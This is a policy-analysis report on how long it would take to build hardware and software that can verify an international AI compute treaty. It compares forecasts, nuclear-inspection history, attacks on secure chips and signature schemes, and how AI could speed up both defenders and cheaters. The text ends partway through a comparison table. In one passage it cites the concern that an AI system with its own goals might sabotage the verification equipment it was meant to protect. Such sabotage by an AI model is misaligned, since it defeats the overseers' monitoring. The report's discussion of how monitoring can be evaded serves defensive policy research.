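Cankaya's design is for covert adversaries, who have much to lose from a single failed attempt. They have less to lose if they can blame the failure on a broken machine. A mismatch in a re-run looks the same whether the owner lied, a cosmic ray changed one bit in a chip's memory, or the analysis software misjudged an unusual case.

If inspectors check 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails, they will get about 110 false alarms a year. An owner whose cheating causes one more alarm each month can plausibly call it another malfunction. But if the inspectors treat every alarm as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse.

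Cankaya wants engineers to run the system long enough to learn which faults are common and what causes them. The two sides would also have to agree in advance how to investigate a fault, with the owner disclosing more at each stage until they know whether the cause was an error or cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for an explanation and escalating to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. Diplomats as well as engineers would have to work out these rules, and an estimate of how long the hardware takes is unlikely to include that negotiation.

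The owner has a similar worry about the inspectors, who could rig a device to leak secret data through deliberate faults, one bit per fault. The two sides would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating the device itself.

A state can also build a copy of the whole system, practise attacks on it in secret, and then try only those that worked reliably. A long period without detected violations would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, and a test by hostile experts before deployment would be worth more.

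### Prototypes so far

Many of the parts exist separately. For instance, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy, time-stamp and record its network traffic, according to Cankaya. This is good evidence that taps work at high speed in a busy data centre, but hardly any evidence that they would work against a state trying to deceive them, because the company installed the devices in its own network.

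A treaty tap would also need to remove messages hidden in the timing or addressing of data. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that does this with a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the circuits, which would be harder to attack. Nobody has built that version. The engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating whether splitters can copy the signals on the fastest links without disrupting them. The result will help determine whether inspectors can monitor training runs directly or only the slower traffic at the edge of a cluster.

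For the re-run, Cankaya has written a program that reproduces the exact rounding of Qwen3 4B, an AI model with about four billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept that he has not yet made efficient. Frontier models are far larger, so speed could become a problem if inspectors want thousands of checks a day.

His backup plan is to replace the guarded room with zero-knowledge proofs. These are mathematical proofs that a computer did a certain calculation, which anyone can check without seeing the secret data that went into it. In one test, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which is about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates what this would mean for a company with 200,000 chips:

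| Chips making proofs | Share of all chips | Proofs per day | False share that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | Above 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | Above 0.028% |

Cankaya expects each proof to cost about ten times as much for a model 100 times larger, which would still be affordable. Harack and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025, when they considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale. The difference is partly that Cankaya would prove only a small sample of the work. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an important open problem, because the proofs use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals.

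None of these tests comes with a date for a complete system. For now, Cankaya wants critics to attack his design on paper, before anyone attacks a prototype in a laboratory.

### Where Oxford and RAND differ

The Oxford and RAND studies disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues estimate how long a determined effort would take if the main ideas work, while Baker and colleagues ask what researchers must solve before a state could rely on the result. Both groups want better network devices, a secure place to re-run computations, and much more testing by experts trying to break the system. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both studies.

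Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, so RAND's lack of a date is also not a forecast of a long wait. They don't claim that the solutions will survive an attack, and neither do Harack and colleagues.

The Oxford estimate looks optimistic because it covers a harder task than the RAND study, which gives no date. In the Oxford study, Harack and colleagues want to cover small data centres and secret military work, while in the RAND study, Baker and colleagues consider only computing on a very large scale. Part of the explanation may be that the one-year crash programme covers only a few key data centres and aims for "politically workable" verification, which may be far less than the full system has to provide.

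The Oxford estimate is also less independent of the earlier ones than it appears. Its authors include Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS and flexHEG reports, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI estimates. Not every author necessarily agrees with every claim, but the agreement between Oxford, CNAS and MIRI on "a few years" partly reflects the judgement of the same small group of people.

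## The case for a decade or more

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, gives the longest of the forecasts for secure AI chips. Its estimate is six to twelve years until chips that resist a state's attacks have replaced the old ones in major data centres. Many hardware-security specialists are at least as doubtful, but few give a number of years. The case for a decade or more therefore also depends on how secure hardware has fared so far and how long nuclear inspectors waited for equipment that both sides could trust.

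### Six to twelve years

The newsletter's estimate starts with the CNAS table's four to eight years for tamper-proofing and subtracts one year for progress since 2024, which leaves three to seven. It then adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres.

The replacement period begins as a calculation. The author assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 1.65-fold each year, in which case factories need about 1.4 years to make as much new computing power as already exists:

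doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.65 ≈ 1.4 years

The author raises this to three to five years because the new chips may take longer to make, and delivering and installing them takes time. More than half of the period therefore comes from the author's judgement about delays. With the faster growth that Petrie and Aarne used for their flexHEG estimate, the same calculation would give only ten months.

Since dangerous AI systems could arrive before tamper-proof chips do, the author also considers a stopgap. Engineers would retrofit existing machines with tamper-evident hardware, and inspectors would visit from time to time. That would take three to eight years.

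| | Tamper-evident retrofits with inspections | Tamper-proof chips |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1–4 years | 3–7 years |
| Installation | 2–4 years | 3–5 years |
| Total | 3–8 years | 6–12 years |
| Ready, counting from early 2026 | 2029 to 2034 | 2032 to 2038 |
| Ready, if chipmakers wait a year for a policy | 2030 to 2035 | 2033 to 2039 |

The post lists each of the later dates one year earlier, for example 2037 instead of 2038, but twelve years from early 2026 is early 2038.

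The retrofit total is probably too long. It allows two to four years for installation, a figure from Petrie and Aarne that already seems to include the research. If so, the total includes that research twice, and a retrofit that went smoothly might take only two to four years altogether.

In other ways the forecast is optimistic. The author calls these dates feasible but not likely. They assume plenty of money and willing chipmakers, and the author doesn't expect either immediately. The extra year for policy also looks short, since Congress had not passed even the much less demanding Chip Security Act after 18 months.

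The same post gives a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, falling to about 15% if governments do nothing to encourage it. This is consistent with the longer forecast, because a product can be on sale for years before most data centres use it, and hardware that is only tamper-evident would be enough to meet the 2030 forecast.

Ansari estimates that the mechanisms a treaty needs most will take "6–8+ years". His estimate is not independent, since he also adds up CNAS figures, but he adds a deadline. Governments can insist on new features in AI chips only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all of them. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in his optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. If chipmakers began in January 2027 and took the five and a half to eight years that his figures add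 up to, they would finish between mid-2032 and January 2035. In the pessimistic scenario that is too late, because a state with its own advanced factories could make chips without the features. These scenarios are too rough to plan around an exact year, but they suggest that a slow project might never reach full coverage.

### Doubts without dates

In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop to discuss how AI chips could help governments verify rules. O'Gara and colleagues, several of them academics who specialise in hardware security, wrote the resulting report. They listed protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors", among the open challenges. They also thought research had to begin well before governments needed the results, because changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach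 commercial production.

Kulp, one of the report's three lead authors, had earlier co-written a RAND report on the same kind of mechanism. Ansari quotes the RAND report's conclusion that "more research is needed" to keep such mechanisms secure when an adversary physically has the chip. He also quotes other researchers who called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

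In a response to the CNAS and RAND proposals, Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, argues that a state that can obtain large numbers of the devices can usually carry out physical attacks on them. It can ruin hundreds while it learns, and needs to succeed only on the ones it uses afterwards. He also expects security patches to be harder to deliver when the adversary owns the chips, so the original design has to be nearly perfect to stay useful for long.

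By Rohlf's standard, the cost of defeating a good design should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Suppose a state spends $10 million to find a programming error that every chip shares. Unlocking 20,000 chips then costs $500 per chip, and unlocking the next 20,000 costs almost nothing. If each chip instead needs $50,000 of laboratory work, the first 20,000 chips cost $1 billion and the next 20,000 cost another $1 billion.

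These prices are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Ansari considers attacks on thousands of chips too expensive to be plausible even for a state, but $1 billion is well within the budget that Scher and Thiergart assume for a cheater. A shortage of specialised laboratories might stop a cheating state before the cost did.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) addresses the most demanding version of the problem. Bellemare works on blockchains, whose users want to rely on chips without trusting the owner or the manufacturer. He therefore assumes an attacker with unlimited skill and money, and a factory that may have altered the design. China would be in much the same position as these users if it had to rely on American-designed chips to verify a treaty.

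Today's trusted execution environments fail this test at several points. The owner might extract the secret key, or the manufacturer might have kept a copy. The finished chip might not match its design, which outsiders usually can't read. The chip's power use might also reveal the data it is working on.

Bellemare sees promising research on each problem. For example, a chip can derive its key from tiny accidental differences in its own transistors, so it doesn't have to store the key where someone could find it with a microscope. Some commercial devices already do this. Other researchers have suggested putting the module that guards the secrets in a small satellite, out of an attacker's reach, which suggests they think it is hard to protect one on the ground.

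Bellemare writes that developing a chip that did all of this, "if possible", would probably take "considerable time". He was trying to start a research programme, and he doesn't estimate how many years it would take.

Another objection comes from Mueller, whom Ansari cites. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari regards this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on several continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody knows whether models trained this way can keep up with the frontier. If they can, Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Building the detectors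 would take about as long, according to the slower hardware forecasts.

At least one estimate in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's range was "total impossibility", but published sceptics mostly claim only that nobody has solved the problem yet.

### The record of commercial secure hardware

University teams with modest budgets have repeatedly defeated trusted execution environments sold by large companies. Intel's SGX, one of the best known, had a series of serious flaws, and Ansari takes its history as a warning that such protection is difficult in practice. A state's laboratories could presumably do at least as well as a university's.

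The makers reply that physical attack was outside the scope of products meant for guarded cloud data centres, and Bellemare and Ansari both describe the scope the same way. It would be unfair to say the products failed, because their makers never promised protection against physical attack.

But that reply doesn't cover every failure. According to Rohlf, trusted execution environments often contain the same kinds of programming error as ordinary software, and an attacker can exploit some of these without touching the machine. Bellemare notes that researchers have also broken smartphone versions, which were designed to withstand some physical attacks.

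The reply also raises a problem for the shorter forecasts. The CNAS estimate depends on chipmakers extending features they already have. If those features were never designed to resist the machine's owner, they give chipmakers less of a head start than CNAS supposed.

The extra work might come from securing designs like Petrie's, which uses thousands of small licence-checking blocks. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once engineers add the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary, such as circuits that detect electrical interference and methods that hide secret numbers from anyone measuring power use. Space on the chip is probably not the main difficulty, because even if the defences tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. But engineers would still have to design the defences,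 test them on real chips, and start again if the tests failed.

Some secure hardware has done better, such as the part of the iPhone that protects sensitive data, which has largely held up in recent years. Rohlf accepts this counterexample but argues that a state would put far more effort into escaping limits on AI than anyone has put into unlocking phones. CNAS (2024) notes that defence products already widely use hardware security mechanisms. This experience should be useful, because armies have to expect that an enemy will capture some of their equipment. But unlike a weapon, a treaty device needs security that satisfies a rival government as well as the one that bought it.

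This record is a strong reason not to trust today's chips against a state. It is weaker evidence of how long more secure ones would take to develop, because no chipmaker seems to have made a full attempt. Even Petrie and his colleagues, who are confident that some version of a flexHEG is feasible, said high physical security "could take several years".

### How long nuclear inspectors waited

Arms control offers a few examples of how long it takes to develop equipment and procedures that rivals will accept.

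| Task | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a ban on all nuclear tests | 1963 to 1996, 33 years | A treaty that had not entered into force by 2023 |
| Develop and test a monitoring system for that ban | About two decades | A worldwide sensor network |
| Notice that nuclear inspections missed secret sites, and begin to fix it | 1968 to 1991, 23 years | Broader powers for inspectors |
| Build electronics that rival states both trust | About three decades so far | Success only with very simple chips |

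The sensor network is the most encouraging. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how an international body, the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing the network's methods before governments agreed on the treaty. The network has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker was later the lead author of the RAND study on six layers of verification.

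The electronics are the closest parallel to a secure AI chip. Inspectors have to trust that an instrument measuring a warhead gives a true answer, and the warhead's owner has to trust that it isn't leaking the design. A guarantee processor or a mutually trusted cluster would have to meet both conditions for an AI model. If Cankaya is right that rivals will never both trust a complicated chip, the plans that depend on one could easily take more than a decade, while his own design might avoid the delay.

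Most of these periods reflect politics as well as engineering. The seismologists had no deadline, and for most of those two decades no government was waiting to install the result. A small field could also do much less work in three decades than a well-funded emergency programme would do in a few years. So the nuclear record shows that the technical work can easily take 20 or 30 years when nobody treats it as urgent, not that it needs that long. AI verification is in roughly that situation now.

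In some respects the nuclear engineers had an easier job. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so a detector at a border can find them, whereas a smuggled AI chip looks like any other electronics. What the engineers had to monitor also stayed the same, so a station built to detect underground explosions can keep working for decades. AI chip designs change every year or two, and a device made for one generation may not fit the next.

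Daley thinks AI verification can't wait decades. He proposes that government agencies, AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists test possible systems together in short cycles, before treaty talks begin, to find out what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

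Daley writes that no seismologist had calculated either number. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying, and each government made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it would accept.

Opponents of a ban also made use of the uncertainty. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, though how well this works depends on the rock, the construction and what other traces the work leaves. Opponents assumed the best conditions for the cheater and argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters answered that the method was hard to carry out and that a state caught using it would face serious consequences. Scientists could narrow this disagreement but not determine how much risk was acceptable.

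A compute treaty would face the same argument, and Daley fears that it could become self-reinforcing. A state worried about spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves the other side less certain. Its sceptics at home then demand closer monitoring, which increases the worry about spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because a program that can spot a banned training run in a data centre's records might also reveal how fast the owner develops new models. The equipment could improve every year without verification ever becoming "ready", because the standard would rise too.

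A simplified calculation shows how far the standard can move. Suppose a covert cheater would gain G if the cheating succeeded and lose L if the other side detected it in time. With a chance of detection p, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from cheating successfully, a chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter a state from cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be above 90%. Engineers can try to measure the chance of detection. The gain depends on what a government believes about AI, especially whether a short lead could become permanent. The penalty depends on how severely other states would react, and they can raise it by agreeing on sanctions in advance.

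A system with a 50% chance of detection would therefore be good enough only in the first case. A negotiator who thinks the second case applies may need the decade of extra engineering. Even that might not be enough because, as Daley points out, a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

### Treaties that worked with imperfect tools

The usual reply to the sceptics is that nuclear treaties never had perfect verification either. In each of the three areas Baker studied (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning tests), the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, and it came after weaker systems. The first American-Soviet limits relied on satellites and presumably spies, and later treaties added on-site inspections.

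Some of the weaker systems failed badly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, inspectors at first concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq came close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and the world found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then began to use powers they had neglected, and dozens of states accepted new agreements that made it easier to look for undeclared sites. None of the secret programmes that the earlier inspections missed produced a weapon before being discovered or abandoned.

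Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn against rejecting mechanisms because they are imperfect, since several incomplete ones could work well together. A covert cheater has to get past all of them. It might open a chip without leaving a mark, but it would also need false network records that survive random checks, a power bill that matches its false account, and staff who never reveal the cheating. It would have to maintain all of this for as long as discovery could still hurt it.

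This is a good argument against waiting for tamper-proof chips, although the nuclear record behind it is thin. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strongest systems. A system that has caught three cheaters out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of catching all three. Successful cheating might also have stayed secret. Baker thinks this is less likely for nuclear weapons, because states usually want others to know they have them. But a state with a banned AI model might prefer to use it in secret.

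Other treaties are less reassuring. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and states have violated it, as Baker and colleagues note. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but as of 2021 no state had ever done so. An AI treaty could create similar inspection rights that governments are too cautious to use.

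Speed is a more serious problem for the comparison. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its stricter agreements had undeclared nuclear activities. That delay may be tolerable when a secret weapons programme takes years. But the owner of a large cluster could break the MIRI draft treaty in less than a day and copy the finished model anywhere. By then, Daley writes, detection provides "information, not a warning". The prospect of punishment might still deter a state from cheating secretly, but only if having the model didn't protect the state from that punishment.

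An early AI treaty could partly make up for weak equipment by requiring continuous monitoring of the largest sites and setting deadlines for owners to answer questions. Neither measure needs a new chip, though a small hidden cluster could still escape detection.

States could also write the later improvements into the treaty from the start. After 1991, stronger nuclear inspections required a new agreement with each state, and some states never signed one. Baker therefore recommends beginning with an incomplete system whose inspectors already have the authority to close its gaps. Drawing on nuclear history, Panda (2026) similarly recommends in *Trust, but P(verify)* that states prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and that they not plan around the worst case. Some of the groundwork is under way. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and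 colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, examine what the two countries could verify together and what the limits are.

The MIRI draft treaty starts with inspectors and leaves room for secure hardware later. If tamper-proof chips took twelve years, the inspectors would work by hand until then, and the treaty would remain vulnerable to any member that decided to break it openly.

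## How AI systems could shorten or lengthen the wait

Most of the forecasts date from January 2024 to July 2025, when AI systems did little engineering on their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. In March 2025, the figure for the best models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months.

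If AI can do work that takes an engineer days, some treaty equipment should take less time to build than the forecasts assumed. But a cheating state can use the same AI systems to look for ways around that equipment. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed.

### Which work AI can speed up

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to translate Bun from one programming language to another. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and the original had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and notes that Anthropic's programming tool has used the new version since June.

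One copy of Claude translated each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed the translation. The reviewers saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught an error that would have released the same piece of memory twice, a flaw that attackers often exploit. Sumner also had a set of tests with a million checks, so he could tell whether the new program behaved like the old one.

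Treaty software has no earlier version to compare it with, and its worst faults may appear only when somebody tries to cause them. AI could probably write firmware for a flexHEG's guarantee processor quickly, but people would first have to decide exactly what the firmware must do. AI seems to be weaker at this kind of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

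Formal proofs have a similar limit. AI can now find difficult proofs, and a computer can check each step, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Engineers might prove that a guarantee processor installs an update only if three of five governments have signed it. The proof would not rule out an attack through the power supply unless the theorem covered electrical faults.

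| Task | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and checking software | Write, translate and test the code | Deciding what the software must do |
| Formal proofs | Find the proof | Making sure it proves the right thing |
| Design review | Search for flaws and backdoors | Confirming that finished chips match the design |
| Chip production | Help with the design | Making and testing real chips |
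| Installation | Plan the work | Sending crews to every machine |
| Inspections | Sort through records and camera footage | Getting into the building and counting chips |
| Negotiation | Draft and compare proposals | Persuading governments to accept one |

The flexHEG research plan calls for 42 to 92 person-years of work, including 28 to 38 for the software work of describing AI workloads and checking them against a treaty's rules. If AI halved that part, the total would fall to between 28 and 73 person-years. Researchers could use the time saved to run more attacks on the prototype.

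AI could also help rival governments check code that neither would accept on the other's word. Petrie and colleagues would make the flexHEG design public, so American and Chinese experts could each have their own AI systems search it for flaws. Two AI systems with similar training might miss the same flaw, though, so clean results from both would be weaker evidence than clean results from two independent reviews.

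### A five-year plan with the software time halved

According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely. Treaty software may also gain less from AI than AI research does, but a factor of two is still reasonable to try.

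Take an invented five-year plan in which each stage has to wait for the one before:

| Stage | Original plan | Software time halved |
|---|---|---|
| Write the firmware and checking software | 18 months | 9 months |
| Make and test the hardware | 18 months | 18 months |
| Let both sides' experts attack it | 12 months | 12 months |
| Install it | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 60 months | 51 months |

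Halving the software time saves nine months, and 85% of the original wait remains. For other plans, if software takes up a share *s* of the total and AI makes that part *k* times faster:

share of the wait that remains = 1 − s + s ÷ k

Here *s* is 0.3. With METR's range for *k*, the plan would take between 48 and 56 months. Even if AI wrote all the software instantly, the plan would still take 42 months. If engineers could write the software while the factory was making the hardware, writing it faster would save no time, because the hardware would still take just as long.

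AI could also shorten the expert attack, and halving that stage too would cut the total to 45 months. But AI could make the attack more thorough, and so more likely to find a flaw in the hardware. If the engineers then had to repeat the 18-month hardware stage, the total would rise to 63 months, longer than the original plan. The equipment would be more secure, though, and a plan that finished on time might have done so only because the attack missed the flaw.

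AI could speed up some verification proposals more than others, because the share of software varies a lot between them. A firmware licence is nearly all software, so AI could shorten most of its development. AI can do much less for a flexHEG built into new chips, because it can't shorten the wait for old chips to lose importance. For monitoring from outside the chip, AI could help most with the analysis software and least with building a data centre that both sides trust.

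### What attackers gain

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of the schemes in use today. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

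HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in this lattice that nobody had exploited before. For a small version of HAWK, exploiting it reduced the expected work to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to give the protection their designers intended. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage.

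An AI model found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, and the person supervising the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography. This matters for a treaty because long survival under expert review is one of the main reasons to trust a security design. With $1 billion, a cheating state could pay for 10,000 searches of this size, and even if most found nothing, it would need only one to succeed. Inspectors should therefore have less confidence in a device that human experts have failed to break, unless AI systems as good as the cheater's have also tried and failed.

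Defenders can run these searches too, but they have to check the results. In a second project, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Claude took a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic expects AI to produce results faster than cryptographers can check them.

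A cheating state has less checking to do than the defenders, because it can try each suspected flaw on a chip it owns and discard those that fail. The defenders have to assess every plausible report, agree on a repair with the other treaty members and install it everywhere. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August 2026 open letter in which AI companies and others wrote that defenders had a "window" to fix old weaknesses with AI, but also predicted more numerous and complicated attacks in the coming months. Treaty members would find it hard to use such a window if each repair needed a new round of negotiation.

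### When a signature scheme fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correct programming doesn't remove them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect the signatures that AI chips use.

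Attestation depends on a chip's digital signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can calculate the chip's secret key from its public key. A state that learned to do that could forge the signatures without opening the chip, so a tamper-evident enclosure would show no marks.

The same attack on the manufacturer's key would let the state sign its own firmware, and an attack on a licence issuer's key would let it sign its own licences. Petrie's licence-checking blocks have no defence against the second attack, because the attacker needs only the public key they store.

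If a chip's firmware can be updated and it has enough protected memory, it can move to a post-quantum scheme by generating a new key pair and signing the new public key with its old key. The signature shows inspectors that both keys belong to the same chip. This has to happen while the old scheme is still secure. Once that scheme is broken, a state could forge the signature and register a key of its own, so inspectors would have to visit each chip and record its new key in person.

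The check at start-up is harder to change. Secure boot begins with a small program and a public key that the factory fixes permanently in the chip, so neither an attacker nor an update can replace them. If that first check uses a broken signature scheme, a state can load false firmware before any post-quantum software starts to run. Engineers would then need a new chip, or a separate component that checks the firmware and can't be bypassed by the owner. Otherwise the treaty would have to rely on methods that don't depend on the chip's signature, such as network taps and re-runs.

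Post-quantum signatures also take up more space. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's new standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing one ML-DSA signature would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times the budget for one of Petrie's blocks. Many blocks could share one larger checking circuit, but an attacker could then concentrate on that circuit, which Petrie's design was meant to prevent.

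Organisations that control their own machines can move fairly quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. The US government, which has more old equipment, has moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The National Security Agency (NSA) has also told operators to identify equipment that they can't update, and warns that some of what they buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This could include AI chips with an older cryptographic scheme fixed in their start-up check.

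A post-quantum scheme chosen now may need replacing later. In November 2026, Anthropic shared separate results on the kind of lattices that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says the new attack doesn't threaten the standard in practice, because it needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks. But the group expects the attack to improve, and it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

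A treaty chip could follow that advice by accepting new firmware only with two signatures from unrelated schemes. A state would have to break both to forge an update. CIRG also wants engineers to be able to replace a failed scheme quickly, which is more awkward under a treaty. An attacker could target any mechanism for replacing keys, so treaty members would have to agree on who could authorise the change. In a flexHEG, several governments would sign it. Those signatures also need a secure scheme, so the replacement must reach the chips before the old scheme fails. The three-monthly updates that Petrie and colleagues suggest would help only if somebody discovered the weakness in time and told the other members.

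That last condition may be the hardest to meet between rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the details. This makes sense for keeping attackers from using the weaknesses. But if China were relying on signed statements from American chips, it would have to consider whether the US already knew how to forge them. Chinese cryptographers would probably want to help choose the schemes and test them with their own AI systems, which would delay the start of a treaty.

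### When the attacker has 100,000 experts

In an appendix to their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart considered whether highly capable AI would make verification ineffective. They argue that governments may not agree on strict limits until AI systems are as good as human experts at many tasks, but engineers are designing verification equipment for a world without such systems. In one study they cite, the most capable attacker is an operation of about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. With expert-level AI, a state's most important operations might have the equivalent of 100,000 people.

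Defenders could also use AI to strengthen their software, but they couldn't quickly replace security features built into millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart also worry that AI might break cryptography that everyone trusts, or find new ways to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. An AI system with its own goals might even sabotage the verification equipment it was supposed to protect. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design equipment now to withstand superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

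The warning about cryptography looks better founded than it did in 2024. One example it gave of what might break cryptography was a quantum computer, and two years later AI models found mathematical weaknesses without one. The comparison with 100,000 people is less convincing for physical attacks. AI could plan such an attack and interpret the measurements, but the state would still need laboratories and time for each chip. Flaws in mathematics or software are the greater danger because the state could exploit them without laboratories or time spent on each chip.

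This is a reason to put as much of the security as possible where inspectors can replace it. Inspectors could change the computers in a few guarded rooms much faster than the start-up keys in 20.2 million chips. Cameras and physical counts don't depend on a chip's signature, although a state could use AI to fake camera footage if it got access to the recordings. Cankaya's glass splitters contain no software to attack, but the computers connected to them do.

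The threat also depends on when a treaty starts. If states wait for perfect equipment while AI keeps improving, the attackers will improve too. An early limit on training could slow that improvement, though it wouldn't affect the models that states already have.

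## Why the estimates differ when put on one clock

The forecasts range from months to twelve years partly because they measure the time to different milestones. Ammann and Dalrymple estimated the time to a prototype, CNAS estimated how long chipmakers would need for development, and Petrie and Aarne estimated the time until chips without a flexHEG no longer mattered at the frontier.

The newest forecast, published in July 2026, is also one of the shortest. It comes from Plan A, a roadmap for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan allows one to two years to develop "trustless" verification technology, which must work without either side trusting the other. The plan would track 98.5% of AI chips, using audited facilities called "whitesites".

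| Estimate | Mechanism | Attacker | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, Jan 2024 | Firmware licences and location checks | Owner who makes little effort | Work begins | Update deployed | Months at best | Chipmakers |
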